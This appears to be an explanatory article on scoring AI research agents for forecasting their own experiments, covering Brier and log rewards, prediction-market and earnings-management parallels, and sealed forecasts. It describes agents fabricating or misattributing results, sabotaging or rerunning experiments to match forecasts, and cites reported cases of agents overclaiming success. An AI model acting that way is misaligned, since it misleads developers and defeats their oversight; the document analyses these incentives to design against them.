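# Who certifies the result when an AI research agent is scored on predicting its own experiments

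## Forecasting one's own experiments: the steps and the roles

An AI research agent is a language model with tools for writing code, running it and reading the output. In machine learning an experiment is mostly a program, so the agent can carry out a whole research cycle alone, from proposing a change to a system, to training or testing the changed version, to writing up what happened. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a numerical reward and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. The developers' choice of what to reward therefore shapes how the agent learns to behave.

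An AI research agent can be rewarded for how well it predicts the results of its own experiments. The agent proposes an experiment and, before running it, states a forecast as a probability or a range for the outcome. It then runs the experiment and reports the result. The resolver, which is a person or a system, decides what the outcome was, and this decision is called the resolution. A formula computes the reward by comparing the forecast with the resolution. If the resolver simply accepts what the agent reported (a self-report), the agent controls both the forecast and the resolution.

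In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) ran most of this sequence with six frontier models. Each model worked from a recent paper on language processing and proposed five small experiments. For each experiment, it specified a "registered event" (a stated statistic passes a preset threshold) and estimated the probability that the event would occur. The model had no further role. A separate agent implemented each experiment, then the study's software deleted the implementation's results, reran the evaluation on a fresh machine and used the new result as the outcome. The study produced 415 experiments from seven papers. Kanke did not reward the models for their forecasts because the aim was to measure their judgement rather than train it.

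### Why reward a forecast at all

An agent could instead be rewarded for good results, such as higher accuracy. It would then get nothing for honestly reporting an experiment that didn't help, and writing that an experiment succeeded is much easier than making it succeed. Many research ideas fail, and more of them fail once the easy gains have run out. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, examined public logs of agents improving machine-learning code and found that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations, compared with 43% from the sixth onwards.

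*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes how training could make misreporting worse. Reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for an entire run. If a successful-looking report earns that reward, training can strengthen false claims along with real work, and a report that admits to partial work may score below one that claims completeness. The paper presents this mechanism as plausible but does not demonstrate it. Misreporting itself is well documented. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, the models consistently reported success despite clear failures, in part because they relied on report files from earlier in the run instead of checking the raw logs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark on which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80%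 of the inspected cases.

An agent can also earn a forecast reward when its experiment fails. If it gives a change a 10% chance of working and the change fails, it receives nearly the full reward. This matters because failed experiments are often informative. Among Kanke's sound experiments in which the forecast event did not occur, reviewers judged the evidence informative in half, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. Predicting first can also improve the experiment. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system that revises causal models by experimenting. Its performance fell notably when the agent could see outcomes before formulating its explanation. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of an unambiguous test rather than to worse individual predictions.

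How much understanding a good forecast shows is debatable. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) froze forecasts for 336 experimental situations before looking at the outcomes, and varied whether the forecasting model saw an agent's explanation of why the planned change should matter. The explanations brought no confirmed gain in accuracy, though the researchers' own description of the mechanism cut the average error by 2.6 percentage points. So a model can forecast tolerably from a general sense of how such changes turn out, even if its stated reasons add nothing. Rewarding accurate forecasts therefore encourages predictive skill, and encourages understanding only where the two go together.

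### The Brier reward

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this definition to agents that forecast the outcome of their own tasks. One strictly proper rule is the Brier reward:

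reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event is recorded as having happened and 0 if not. Suppose an agent believes a change to a training recipe has a 70% chance of raising a model's accuracy to at least 73%. The table gives the agent's reward for four possible forecasts.

| Stated probability | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Expected reward at a belief of 0.7 |
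|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The honest statement gives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Stating 0.9 instead raises the reward slightly if the predicted result occurs but lowers it much more if it doesn't, for an average of 0.75. If the agent believes the probability is q and states p, its expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The last term is the penalty for misstating its belief, and it is zero only when p = q.

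In that argument, y is a fact the agent cannot change. An agent that can influence the event, or the record of it, can raise its reward in ways other than stating 0.7.

The middle term, q(1 − q), causes a separate problem when the agent picks its own experiments. It is largest at q = 0.5 and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain, so an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 in the first case and about 0.99 in the second. Uncorrected, the reward therefore favours experiments that aren't worth running. A natural fix is to subtract what an outside forecaster would have scored on the same experiment, but Kanke's data suggest that this might leave little. On the Brier scale used here, the agents averaged 0.808, against 0.760 for a forecaster that gave every experiment the event rate of the other papers. But the agents scored only 0.006 higher than a fresh instance of the same model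 that had read only the source paper and the registered proposals (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.021).

Forecasts can also be ranges, which have proper scoring rules too. Ning and colleagues score an 80% range by adding its width to ten times the distance by which it misses the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the accuracy comes out at 72.6%, a range of 72 to 74 scores 2.0, which is its width. A narrower range of 73.2 to 73.8 scores 6.6, with 0.6 for its width and 6.0 for the miss. For 95% ranges, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement in experimental agents, multiplies the miss by 40, because a forecaster who claims more certainty should be penalized more for being wrong.

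### One experiment, four roles

In the recipe example, a hypothetical image classifier reaches 72.0% accuracy on a fixed test set. An agent proposes a new learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size at each point in training, and registers the event "accuracy of at least 73%" with probability 0.7. It trains the classifier and measures 72.6%. The change helped, but accuracy stayed below 73%, so y is 0 and the reward is 0.51. The agent has acted as forecaster, experimenter, reporter and resolver.

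As forecaster, the agent supplies the event and its probability of 0.7. It can misjudge the probability or define the event too loosely. "At least 73%" needs a test set, a number of training runs and a rule for rounding, or the outcome will be open to dispute. The choice of threshold can also determine whether the event happens. On one of Kanke's source papers, four sets of proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. The event happened for the three sets that required a gap of at least 5 percentage points, but not for the fourth, which required 8.

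The experimenter writes the code and trains the model, and can introduce bugs in doing so. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, describe implementations in which a model imposed its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and fell back on a trivial prediction. The experimenter can also deliberately steer the experiment so that its outcome matches the forecast, while reporting only real numbers. An agent that had put the chance of success at 0.1 could cut training short, and one that had put it at 0.9 could retrain from different random starting points until some run passed 73%.

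The reporter's job is to write down "72.6%". *Beyond fabrication* distinguishes two ways this can fail: fabrication, where nothing produced the reported number, and misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might accidentally copy 73.4% from the validation column, which would raise the reward from 0.51 to 0.91. Both failures are false reports because the recorded outcome differs from what the experiment produced.

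The resolver compares the report with the registered event. This takes no judgement when the accuracy is 72.6%, but it does when the accuracy is 72.96%, which rounds to 73.0%, or when the run passes 73% halfway through and crashes near the end. The resolver then has to decide which number counts, and a resolver with a stake in the answer can bias that decision without misreporting any figure.

One agent need not hold all four roles. Kanke left the models only the forecasting, and *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of experimental judgement, gives the research decisions and the coding to different agents. It matters which role is reassigned, though. An impartial resolver does nothing about steering, because the run did produce the reported number.

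### How well models forecast research results

As of late 2026, the best models forecast machine-learning experiments much better than chance but still make many errors. Bansal and colleagues collected 288 model-written ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight data-science tasks, ran them, and asked five models to predict each new score from the idea and the code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions explained about half the variation in outcomes (R² of 0.49), and like every other model it underestimated the large changes. Its accuracy varied widely by task, with an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

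Records of earlier experiments can make forecasts much more accurate. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well predicted gains ranked experiments, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. Across five research settings, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.77 once the model could read results from the same setting. In one of those settings they compared 13 models, and the weakest model with records outperformed the strongest model without them. A long history can also reduce accuracy if the forecaster doesn't see it in a usable form. Ji and Ding had models pick the better of two proposed changes. Accuracy fell from 82.8% at the start of a run to 56.9% once three or more successful changes had accumulated, while the models became more willing to give a verdict. Giving the models a short list of similar past attempts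 and their outcomes raised accuracy at that later stage to 83.5%.

Models' confidence is less reliable than their predictions. In Ning and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, ranges that should have contained 80% of the outcomes contained about half. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, models read the logs of their own finished runs and forecast the hidden score. Every model guessed too high on average, by 13 to 40 points. In Kanke's study, however, two Claude models gave probabilities below the rate at which the events they were forecasting occurred. Forecasts have been less accurate outside computing. On *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions from published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, the best models answered 14 to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%. Unlike the models, the experts could tell which questions they were able to answer.

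In nearly all of this work, the outcome comes from a source the forecaster does not control. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took their outcomes from conference papers. After training on 6,000 past pairs of ideas, their system picked the better idea 77% of the time. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used public leaderboards and reached the same accuracy with a much smaller model. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) has agents rank wet-lab experiments and keeps the measured values outside the agent's environment. Bansal and colleagues let a model run its own idea, but their evaluator runs the training script itself, ignores any existing submission file and computes the score. All these accuracy figures therefore measure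 how well the models forecast, but don't show how the same models would behave if their own reports determined the score.

### Has anyone trained on self-reported outcomes?

Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no system that was trained on its own reports of how its forecasts turned out. The nearest case is *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a coding agent to write down, before each command, whether the check it is about to run will pass and whether the command will exit cleanly, and then to commit to that forecast or abstain. A deterministic program reads the real outcome from the execution result. A correct commitment receives a fixed reward and a wrong one a larger penalty, set so that committing is worthwhile only above a target accuracy. (At a target of 80%, the penalty would be four times the reward.) Over training, the largest model's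 share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. It then solved 57.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, against 51.0% for a matched agent without forecasts.

The same agent also writes a one-sentence summary of what it has established so far. Ge and colleagues give that sentence no training signal because nothing checks it. The same objection would apply to an outcome the agent reported itself. In their setup, the agent doesn't report or resolve outcomes, but it is still the experimenter. This leaves it some room to steer the outcome, since it can write a test script whose result it already knows.

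Other systems come close to this setup. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) trains a critic to forecast whether a research episode will succeed, and the environment's success condition determines whether it did. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces slow experiments during training with scores predicted by a second model. These scores can be wrong, but the agent doesn't write them. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), one version of an agent loop kept or rejected each change based only on the agent's own report. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, so the loop accepted every change, but these reports were not used for training.

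Companies may train in ways they don't publish. For the published work, the explanation is probably just that in coding and machine learning a program can usually read the score directly from the run, so nobody needs to ask the agent.

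## Why self-reported outcomes move the incentive to fabricate

Suppose a developer does ask the agent, and computes the Brier reward from its answer without checking it. In the classifier example, the agent believed its new learning-rate schedule had a 0.7 chance of reaching 73% accuracy. It could then follow any of these strategies:

| Strategy | Reward if the event happens (70%) | Reward if it does not (30%) | Average |
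|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.7, report truthfully | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Forecast 0.7, always report success | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Forecast 1.0, always report success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forecasting 0 and always reporting failure would also pay 1.00.

This agent can get a perfect score whatever it believes. If it gave the schedule only a 5% chance of success, it could still forecast 1.0, report success and collect the full reward. For an agent that reports outcomes honestly, the penalty (p − q)² is smallest when the stated probability p equals its belief q. If the agent makes up the outcome, its score no longer depends on q, so the developer can't rely on its forecasts or its reported results.

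Occasional lying distorts the forecasts too. If the agent reports half of its failures as successes, the probability of a recorded success is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and forecasting 0.85 maximizes the agent's expected reward. The Brier reward is still a proper scoring rule, but it now rewards the agent for stating its belief about the record instead of its belief about the experiment.

### What one false report earns

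Take a forecast p above 0.5 for an event that then fails to happen. An honest report pays 1 − p², and a false report of success pays 1 − (1 − p)². The gain from lying is the difference:

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

If the forecast is below 0.5 and the event happens, the same subtraction gives 1 − 2p. In both cases the gain is |2p − 1|, twice the distance between the forecast and 0.5. At a forecast of 0.7, a false report raises the score by 0.40, from 0.51 to 0.91. When the outcome agrees with the forecast, a false report would lower the score by the same amount, so an agent that only maximizes its score will report falsely only after a miss.

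The gain from a false report depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* points out that developers train language models on its negative, the cross-entropy loss. If an agent gives an outcome a probability p above 0.5 and the outcome doesn't happen, falsely reporting that it did raises the score from ln(1 − p) to ln p, a gain of ln(p/(1 − p)).

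| Forecast | Gain from a false report, Brier | Gain from a false report, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier gain never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic gain has no upper limit, and each additional 9 in the forecast adds about 2.3. A fixed penalty that outweighs every possible Brier gain will therefore be too small to deter some logarithmic gains, unless the developer caps how confident a forecast may be.

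Confident forecasters who are well calibrated rarely miss, so they have few occasions to lie. An agent that forecasts 0.99 and is right 99% of the time could report a miss as a hit and improve its Brier score by 0.98 on that experiment, but it misses only once in a hundred experiments. If its forecasts are honest, an agent's average gain per experiment from such lies is (1 − p)(2p − 1) for a forecast p above 0.5, which peaks at 0.125 when p is 0.75.

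Range forecasts have the same weakness. The range of 73.2% to 73.8% scored 6.6 (lower is better) because it missed the true accuracy of 72.6%. Reporting 73.2% instead would lower the score to 0.6. An agent that planned to misreport from the start could forecast a single value, report that value as its result and score 0, the best possible score.

### Compared with paying for success

An alternative is to reward the agent for good results, for instance with 1 point for a reported success and 0 for a reported failure. If an experiment has a 0.2 chance of success, an honest agent averages 0.2 points. In each of the 80% of cases where the experiment fails, the agent could gain a full point by inventing a success.

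Under the forecast reward, an agent that honestly forecasts a 0.2 chance of success receives 0.84 on average. It receives 0.96 when the experiment fails, so it has no reason to misreport a failure. In the 20% of cases where the experiment works, it has an incentive to lie, because it receives 0.36 for reporting the success and 0.96 for inventing a failure. The table makes the same comparison for other experiments, assuming the agent forecasts honestly and falsifies only the report.

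| Chance of success | Paying for success: cases where a lie pays | Average gain | Forecast reward: cases where a lie pays | Average gain | Invented result under the forecast reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.12 | Failure |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.12 | Success |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.08 | Success |

An agent can gain more by falsifying its forecast as well as its result. If an experiment has probability q of success, an honest agent scores 1 − q(1 − q) on average. An agent that forecasts with certainty and reports a matching result scores 1, so its average gain is q(1 − q). Under a reward for success, always reporting success gains 1 − q on average. Switching to the forecast reward therefore multiplies the gain from dishonesty by q, provided that both rewards run from 0 to 1 and carry the same weight in training.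 This removes 95% of the gain for an experiment with a 5% chance of success, but only 10% for one with a 90% chance.

Scoring an agent on its forecasts is an improvement over rewarding success, since many research ideas are unlikely to succeed. The agent no longer gets a high score just for reporting a surprising result. If it honestly forecasts a 0.05 chance of success and then claims a breakthrough, it scores about 0.10, whereas it would have received the full reward if it were rewarded for success.

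An agent scored on its predictions has a reason to hide unexpected successes, which are often the most valuable results. A false report of failure may also be harder to correct than a false report of success, because it gives nobody a reason to try the idea again, while a developer who adopts an invented improvement has some chance of noticing that it does not work.

### Changing the experiment, or choosing an easy one

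An agent can get almost as much reward by steering the result as by reporting a false one. Suppose each training run gives the classifier a 0.7 chance of passing 73%, with the outcome decided by random variation between runs. An agent that trains it three times and keeps the best run will pass with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. It can forecast 0.97, submit a real measurement and expect a reward of about 0.97, compared with 0.79 for one honest run.

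Deliberately making an experiment fail is even easier. An agent can forecast a 0% chance that accuracy will reach 73%, set the learning rate so high that training breaks down, and earn the full reward by truthfully reporting that accuracy stayed below that. Rewarding forecasts creates this problem, since an agent rewarded for success would have no reason to sabotage its experiment.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company market on whether a product will launch successfully, which could reward an employee for sabotaging the launch. They worked out which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding such harmful actions. In the worst case, a mechanism with this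 protection costs more than one without it, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

Because the reward favours near-certain outcomes, an agent can also score well without lying or interfering, by choosing trivial things to predict. It could register the event "accuracy of at least 10%" for a classifier that already reaches 72%, forecast 0.999 and be right. An independent resolver would confirm the result. The same reward can bias the agent's recommendations towards predictable options. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers an expert who predicts the consequences of each action open to a decision maker. Rewarding the expert for accuracy gives it a reason to push the decision maker towards the more predictable actions. Hudson proposes scoring several experts against one another in a zero-sum contest, which removes their incentive to influence the choice.

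### What scoring rules take for granted

The case for honesty under a proper scoring rule depends on an assumption that McCarthy stated in a 1956 paper, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is whoever asks for the forecast.

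Steering violates this assumption. A false report leaves the event unchanged, so strictly speaking it doesn't. But it does violate a separate assumption that Renooij's *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth* identifies in the Brier score and other existing scores, namely that someone can observe the outcome with certainty. Renooij's proposed score allows for genuine uncertainty about the truth, but with self-reports the observer also has a stake in the reported outcome.

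Oesterheld and colleagues later studied what happens when McCarthy's assumption fails because the forecast itself shifts the odds, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and its readers rush to withdraw their money. A forecast is honest here if it matches the probability that holds after the forecaster states it. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is honest but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except when it rules out some outcome.

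A research agent that worked harder for the results it had forecast would influence the outcomes it was scored on. Suppose the real chance of success is 0.7 when the agent states 0.7, and each 10 percentage points it adds to its stated probability raise the real chance by 2 points. The expected Brier reward is then highest when the agent states 0.77, although the real chance is only 0.71. If each 10 points raised the real chance by 4, the agent would do best to state certainty about an event with an 82% chance. So even moderate influence can make a sensible forecaster overconfident without any false reports.

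Several partial remedies exist, but all of them use the observed outcome to calculate the payment, so none protects against an agent that can write down whatever outcome it likes. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules that keep the misstatement as small as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Boeken and colleagues show that the forecasting problem becomes well defined if the forecaster conditions on whatever carries its influence to the outcome. They find that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even then, but identify special cases and alternative scores that work. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows that when experts care what decision follows from their forecast, a payment that offsets a known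 stake makes honesty optimal again.

### Markets where traders can move the outcome

Such incentives can also arise in prediction markets, where several people have a stake in the outcome. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses a company market in which employees bet on whether a project will finish by its deadline. The employees can also raise or lower the project's chances at some cost to themselves. In the model, every trader works to bring about the outcome they bet on, so those who bet against the project try to hinder it.

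When two equally risk-averse traders with different starting beliefs try to influence the event they are betting on, their efforts cancel out only if the market price is exactly one half. At any other price, the trader whose belief is closer to 50% pushes harder, because the same effort changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. The effort on both sides is partly wasted, and the market changes the event it was supposed to predict. An agent working alone has nobody betting against it, so its efforts are not even partly offset.

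Adding a second person with the same kind of stake may not help. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model two traders, Alice and Bob, who each hold a private signal about the truth. They take turns adjusting a shared forecast, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. Each then votes yes or no, and the average vote decides the outcome. Once Alice has raised the forecast, she earns more by voting yes than by voting no, whatever her private signal and however Bob votes.

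If Bob is likely to trade too, he and Alice end up colluding without needing to communicate. Under a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score, Alice can move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75, and Bob can then move it to 1. Both then vote yes, and Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625. Alice stops at 0.75 because if she went higher, Bob would do better to vote no and forecast a split. The final forecast is perfectly accurate but contains very little of the private information the market was meant to collect.

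Collusion can make the forecast uninformative even if Bob probably won't trade. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives an example with the quadratic rule in which Alice thinks Bob's signal is favourable with probability 0.75. The forecast stays informative only if the chance that Bob stays out of the market is above 95%. The paper also describes similar incentives on Augur, a prediction market platform where participants called reporters vote on what happened and may bet on the same markets. A reporter who does both is in a position close to that of an AI agent resolving its own forecasts.

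*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) provides the clearest field evidence. In February 2026 the betting platform Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price past the starting level. In the paper's model, a manipulator does this only when the price has moved against her, because otherwise the contract will pay anyway, and she makes a profit on average. An agent that falsifies results only when its predictions were wrong follows the same logic.

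The trading data fit this account. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each contract closed, and prices partly reversed soon afterwards. Dai and colleagues looked at the tenth of windows with unusually heavy late trading. When that trading went against a side that the market had given a 90 to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, which made a combined profit of $8.2 million in those windows over two months. They inferred manipulation from profits and trading patterns, not from direct evidence of intent.

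In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the researchers' criteria made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. The same accounts made $8,000 over the next 79 days. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had selected them for their earlier profits. But late pushes against the favourite also no longer succeeded more often than chance, which suggests that the new rule caused most of the decline. A research agent's forecast could similarly be resolved on the average of several runs fixed in advance, which would make one lucky run count for much less but wouldn't prevent false reports.

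### Managers who forecast their own earnings

Company managers are a closer human parallel than traders, because they publish forecasts of their earnings and later prepare the accounts that show whether they were right. Accounting rules leave them some discretion, for example over how much revenue to recognize before customers have paid. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1999 study by Kasznik of companies that issued annual forecasts. Those whose earnings would otherwise have fallen short of the forecast tended to make accounting choices that raised reported earnings. Kasznik attributed this to managers' fear of lawsuits and of losing credibility.

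Managers can also change the business itself. The chief financial officers in Graham et al. (2005) considered it very important to meet earnings benchmarks, such as analysts' consensus estimate. They described a conflict between short-term earnings and the investments that would create the most value. Cutting a worthwhile investment to reach a target is steering, because the reported earnings are real.

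However, issuing forecasts does not seem to make accounts less reliable overall. Call and colleagues compared companies that forecast their quarterly earnings with similar companies that did not, and found fewer signs of manipulated accounts among the forecasters. Regular forecasters showed fewer signs than occasional ones. They found no difference between companies that issued only annual forecasts, the kind Kasznik studied, and similar companies that issued none. These findings are compatible with Kasznik's because he studied what managers do when they are about to miss a forecast, while Call and colleagues averaged over hits and misses.

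Call and colleagues suggest that forecasts help shareholders monitor managers, and that managers who can guide expectations have less need to adjust the results. The companies they studied chose to issue forecasts, so the comparison may not carry over to companies required to. An AI agent rewarded on unchecked self-reports would have the same motive as managers to adjust its results, but no shareholders, auditors or courts to restrain it.

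### Honest mistakes have the same effect

An agent that sincerely misreads its results distorts the scores in the same way as one that misreports them on purpose. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 119 research runs by AI agents. Two of the benchmarks recorded the real result of each experiment, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's own verdict. They counted an experiment as a real improvement if it beat the best result so far in that run.

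In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements were real improvements. In a set of chip-design tasks, 29% were. The verdicts in the speed contest were still somewhat informative, since just 1% of the results that agents read as no improvement were in fact improvements. Shi and colleagues attribute the overclaiming there to noise, because rerunning an identical configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. In chip design the verdicts were almost uninformative, since experiments that the agents called improvements beat the previous best about as often (29%) as experiments they did not comment on (31%).

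The study did not collect forecasts, but its figures show how such errors would affect a forecast reward. Suppose two agents had forecast the speed-contest results that agents read as improvements, one giving every experiment a 0.9 chance of improvement and the other 0.16.

| Forecast | Average reward using the agents' verdicts | Average reward using the logged results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
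| 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.87 |

On these experiments, self-reporting reverses the ranking, giving the overconfident agent nearly the maximum score and the accurate one a heavy penalty. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen both the inflated forecasts and the habit of reading results generously enough to confirm them. This would happen whether or not the agent intends to deceive, because training depends only on the reward.

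In some of the runs, agents also steered their results, although nobody was rewarding forecasts. In three of the four cases of rule-breaking by OpenAI's GPT models on one benchmark, the agent reran the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score.

Misread results also affect what the agents try next. In the speed contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. Agents there followed up 91% of the results they considered improvements and 20% of those they did not, so they would usually have abandoned a real success that they had recorded as a failure. In the chip-design runs, the two rates were much closer, at 52% and 60%.

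## Sealing the forecast before the run

An agent that can still edit its forecast after the run can earn a perfect score without misreporting the result. If the classifier reaches 72.6%, the agent can change its forecast for "at least 73%" from 0.7 to 0, report the true accuracy and receive 1.00 instead of 0.51. To prevent this, the agent has to commit to its forecast before the experiment starts, in a form that others can check later. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Cryptography lets an agent do the same while keeping its forecast secret until the result is in.

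### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. No published method can find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. An agent can use such a function to seal a forecast in six steps:

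1. The agent writes down the forecast in a fixed format, for example "accuracy of at least 73%, probability 0.70".
2. It adds a salt, which is a long random number that it keeps secret.
3. It computes the hash of the forecast and salt together, and sends it to a service that publishes the hash with the time of receipt.
4. It runs the experiment.
5. It reveals the forecast and the salt.
6. The resolver hashes them again, and accepts the forecast only if the result equals the published hash.

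Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the message, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it as two different messages. The fixed format in step 1 helps with binding. If the agent joined its fields without separators, "1" followed by "23" would produce the same text, and so the same hash, as "12" followed by "3".

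Adding a random salt before hashing keeps the forecast hidden. Without it, anyone who knows how the agent words its forecasts could hash all 101 versions, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and see which one matches. A 256-bit salt gives each version about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, too many to try.

Longer forecasts need a salt too. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents forecast events that people bet on at Polymarket. Each agent commits to about seven probabilities at once, in steps of a hundredth of a percentage point, which allows about 10²⁸ combinations. But a rival who guesses that every forecast is a whole percentage within 10 points of the market price has only 21⁷, or 1.8 billion, combinations to try, which a computer can do in minutes. The benchmark therefore adds a 32-byte salt.

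A developer training its own agent may not need a hash, because it can save the forecast in plain text before letting the agent start the run. Secrecy becomes useful when someone else runs or judges the experiment and seeing the forecast could bias them, or when several agents forecast the same experiment and could copy one another.

### Who vouches for the time

An agent can compute a hash after the run as easily as before it, so the date has to come from someone else. Many researchers rely on git, which records successive versions of a project's files, but git lets users choose the date on each version and rewrite a private project's history. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of self-modifying agents, acknowledges that its dates are therefore self-asserted, and describes a plan to use a public timestamp service for its main experiment. The dates in *LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that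 writes database queries, also come from the researchers' own records. Most of its plans entered the project's history minutes or hours before the first results, but one test's plan and results entered together, so an outsider cannot tell which came first.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used an outside timestamp for a study of whether language models recheck outdated memories. The author hashed 23 files covering the design, prompts, scoring and exclusion rules, and sent the combined hash to OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. The first scored episode began 96 seconds later. Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, so the blockchain alone can't prove such a short gap.

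For quick experiments, it is more reliable to block the run until the forecast is sealed. Nakayashiki's software would not start until it found the registration record. The project described in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) had no such barrier. Its researchers wrote a script to block publication of any experiment that lacked an earlier registration, but found no evidence that anyone had ever switched it on. That left them with git's timestamp, which they call "a record, not a gate".

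### What to seal besides the number

A sealed probability means little if the agent can choose afterwards which event it refers to. The table shows what a full seal could contain in the classifier example, and what omitting each item would let the agent do.

| Item | Sealed wording | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the new learning-rate schedule bring accuracy to the threshold? | Say that the forecast was about another change |
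| Metric | Share of test images classified correctly at the end of training | Report the best moment in training, or the validation score |
| Threshold | 73.0%, with no rounding up | Count 72.96% as a success |
| Code | Hashes of the training and scoring scripts | Weaken the training after forecasting failure |
| Data | Hashes of the training and test files | Remove difficult test images |
| Seed policy | One run, with a seed drawn after sealing | Train three times and keep the best run |
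| Crashed runs | One restart from the same seed, then the forecast counts as failed | Stop runs that are going badly |
| Decision rule | The scoring script prints "yes" or "no", and that answer is final | Argue about unclear cases |

Sealing the code prevents later changes, but an agent can still seal a script that it has already rigged to fail, for example with an absurd learning rate. The setting is then on record, but someone has to read the script to notice it.

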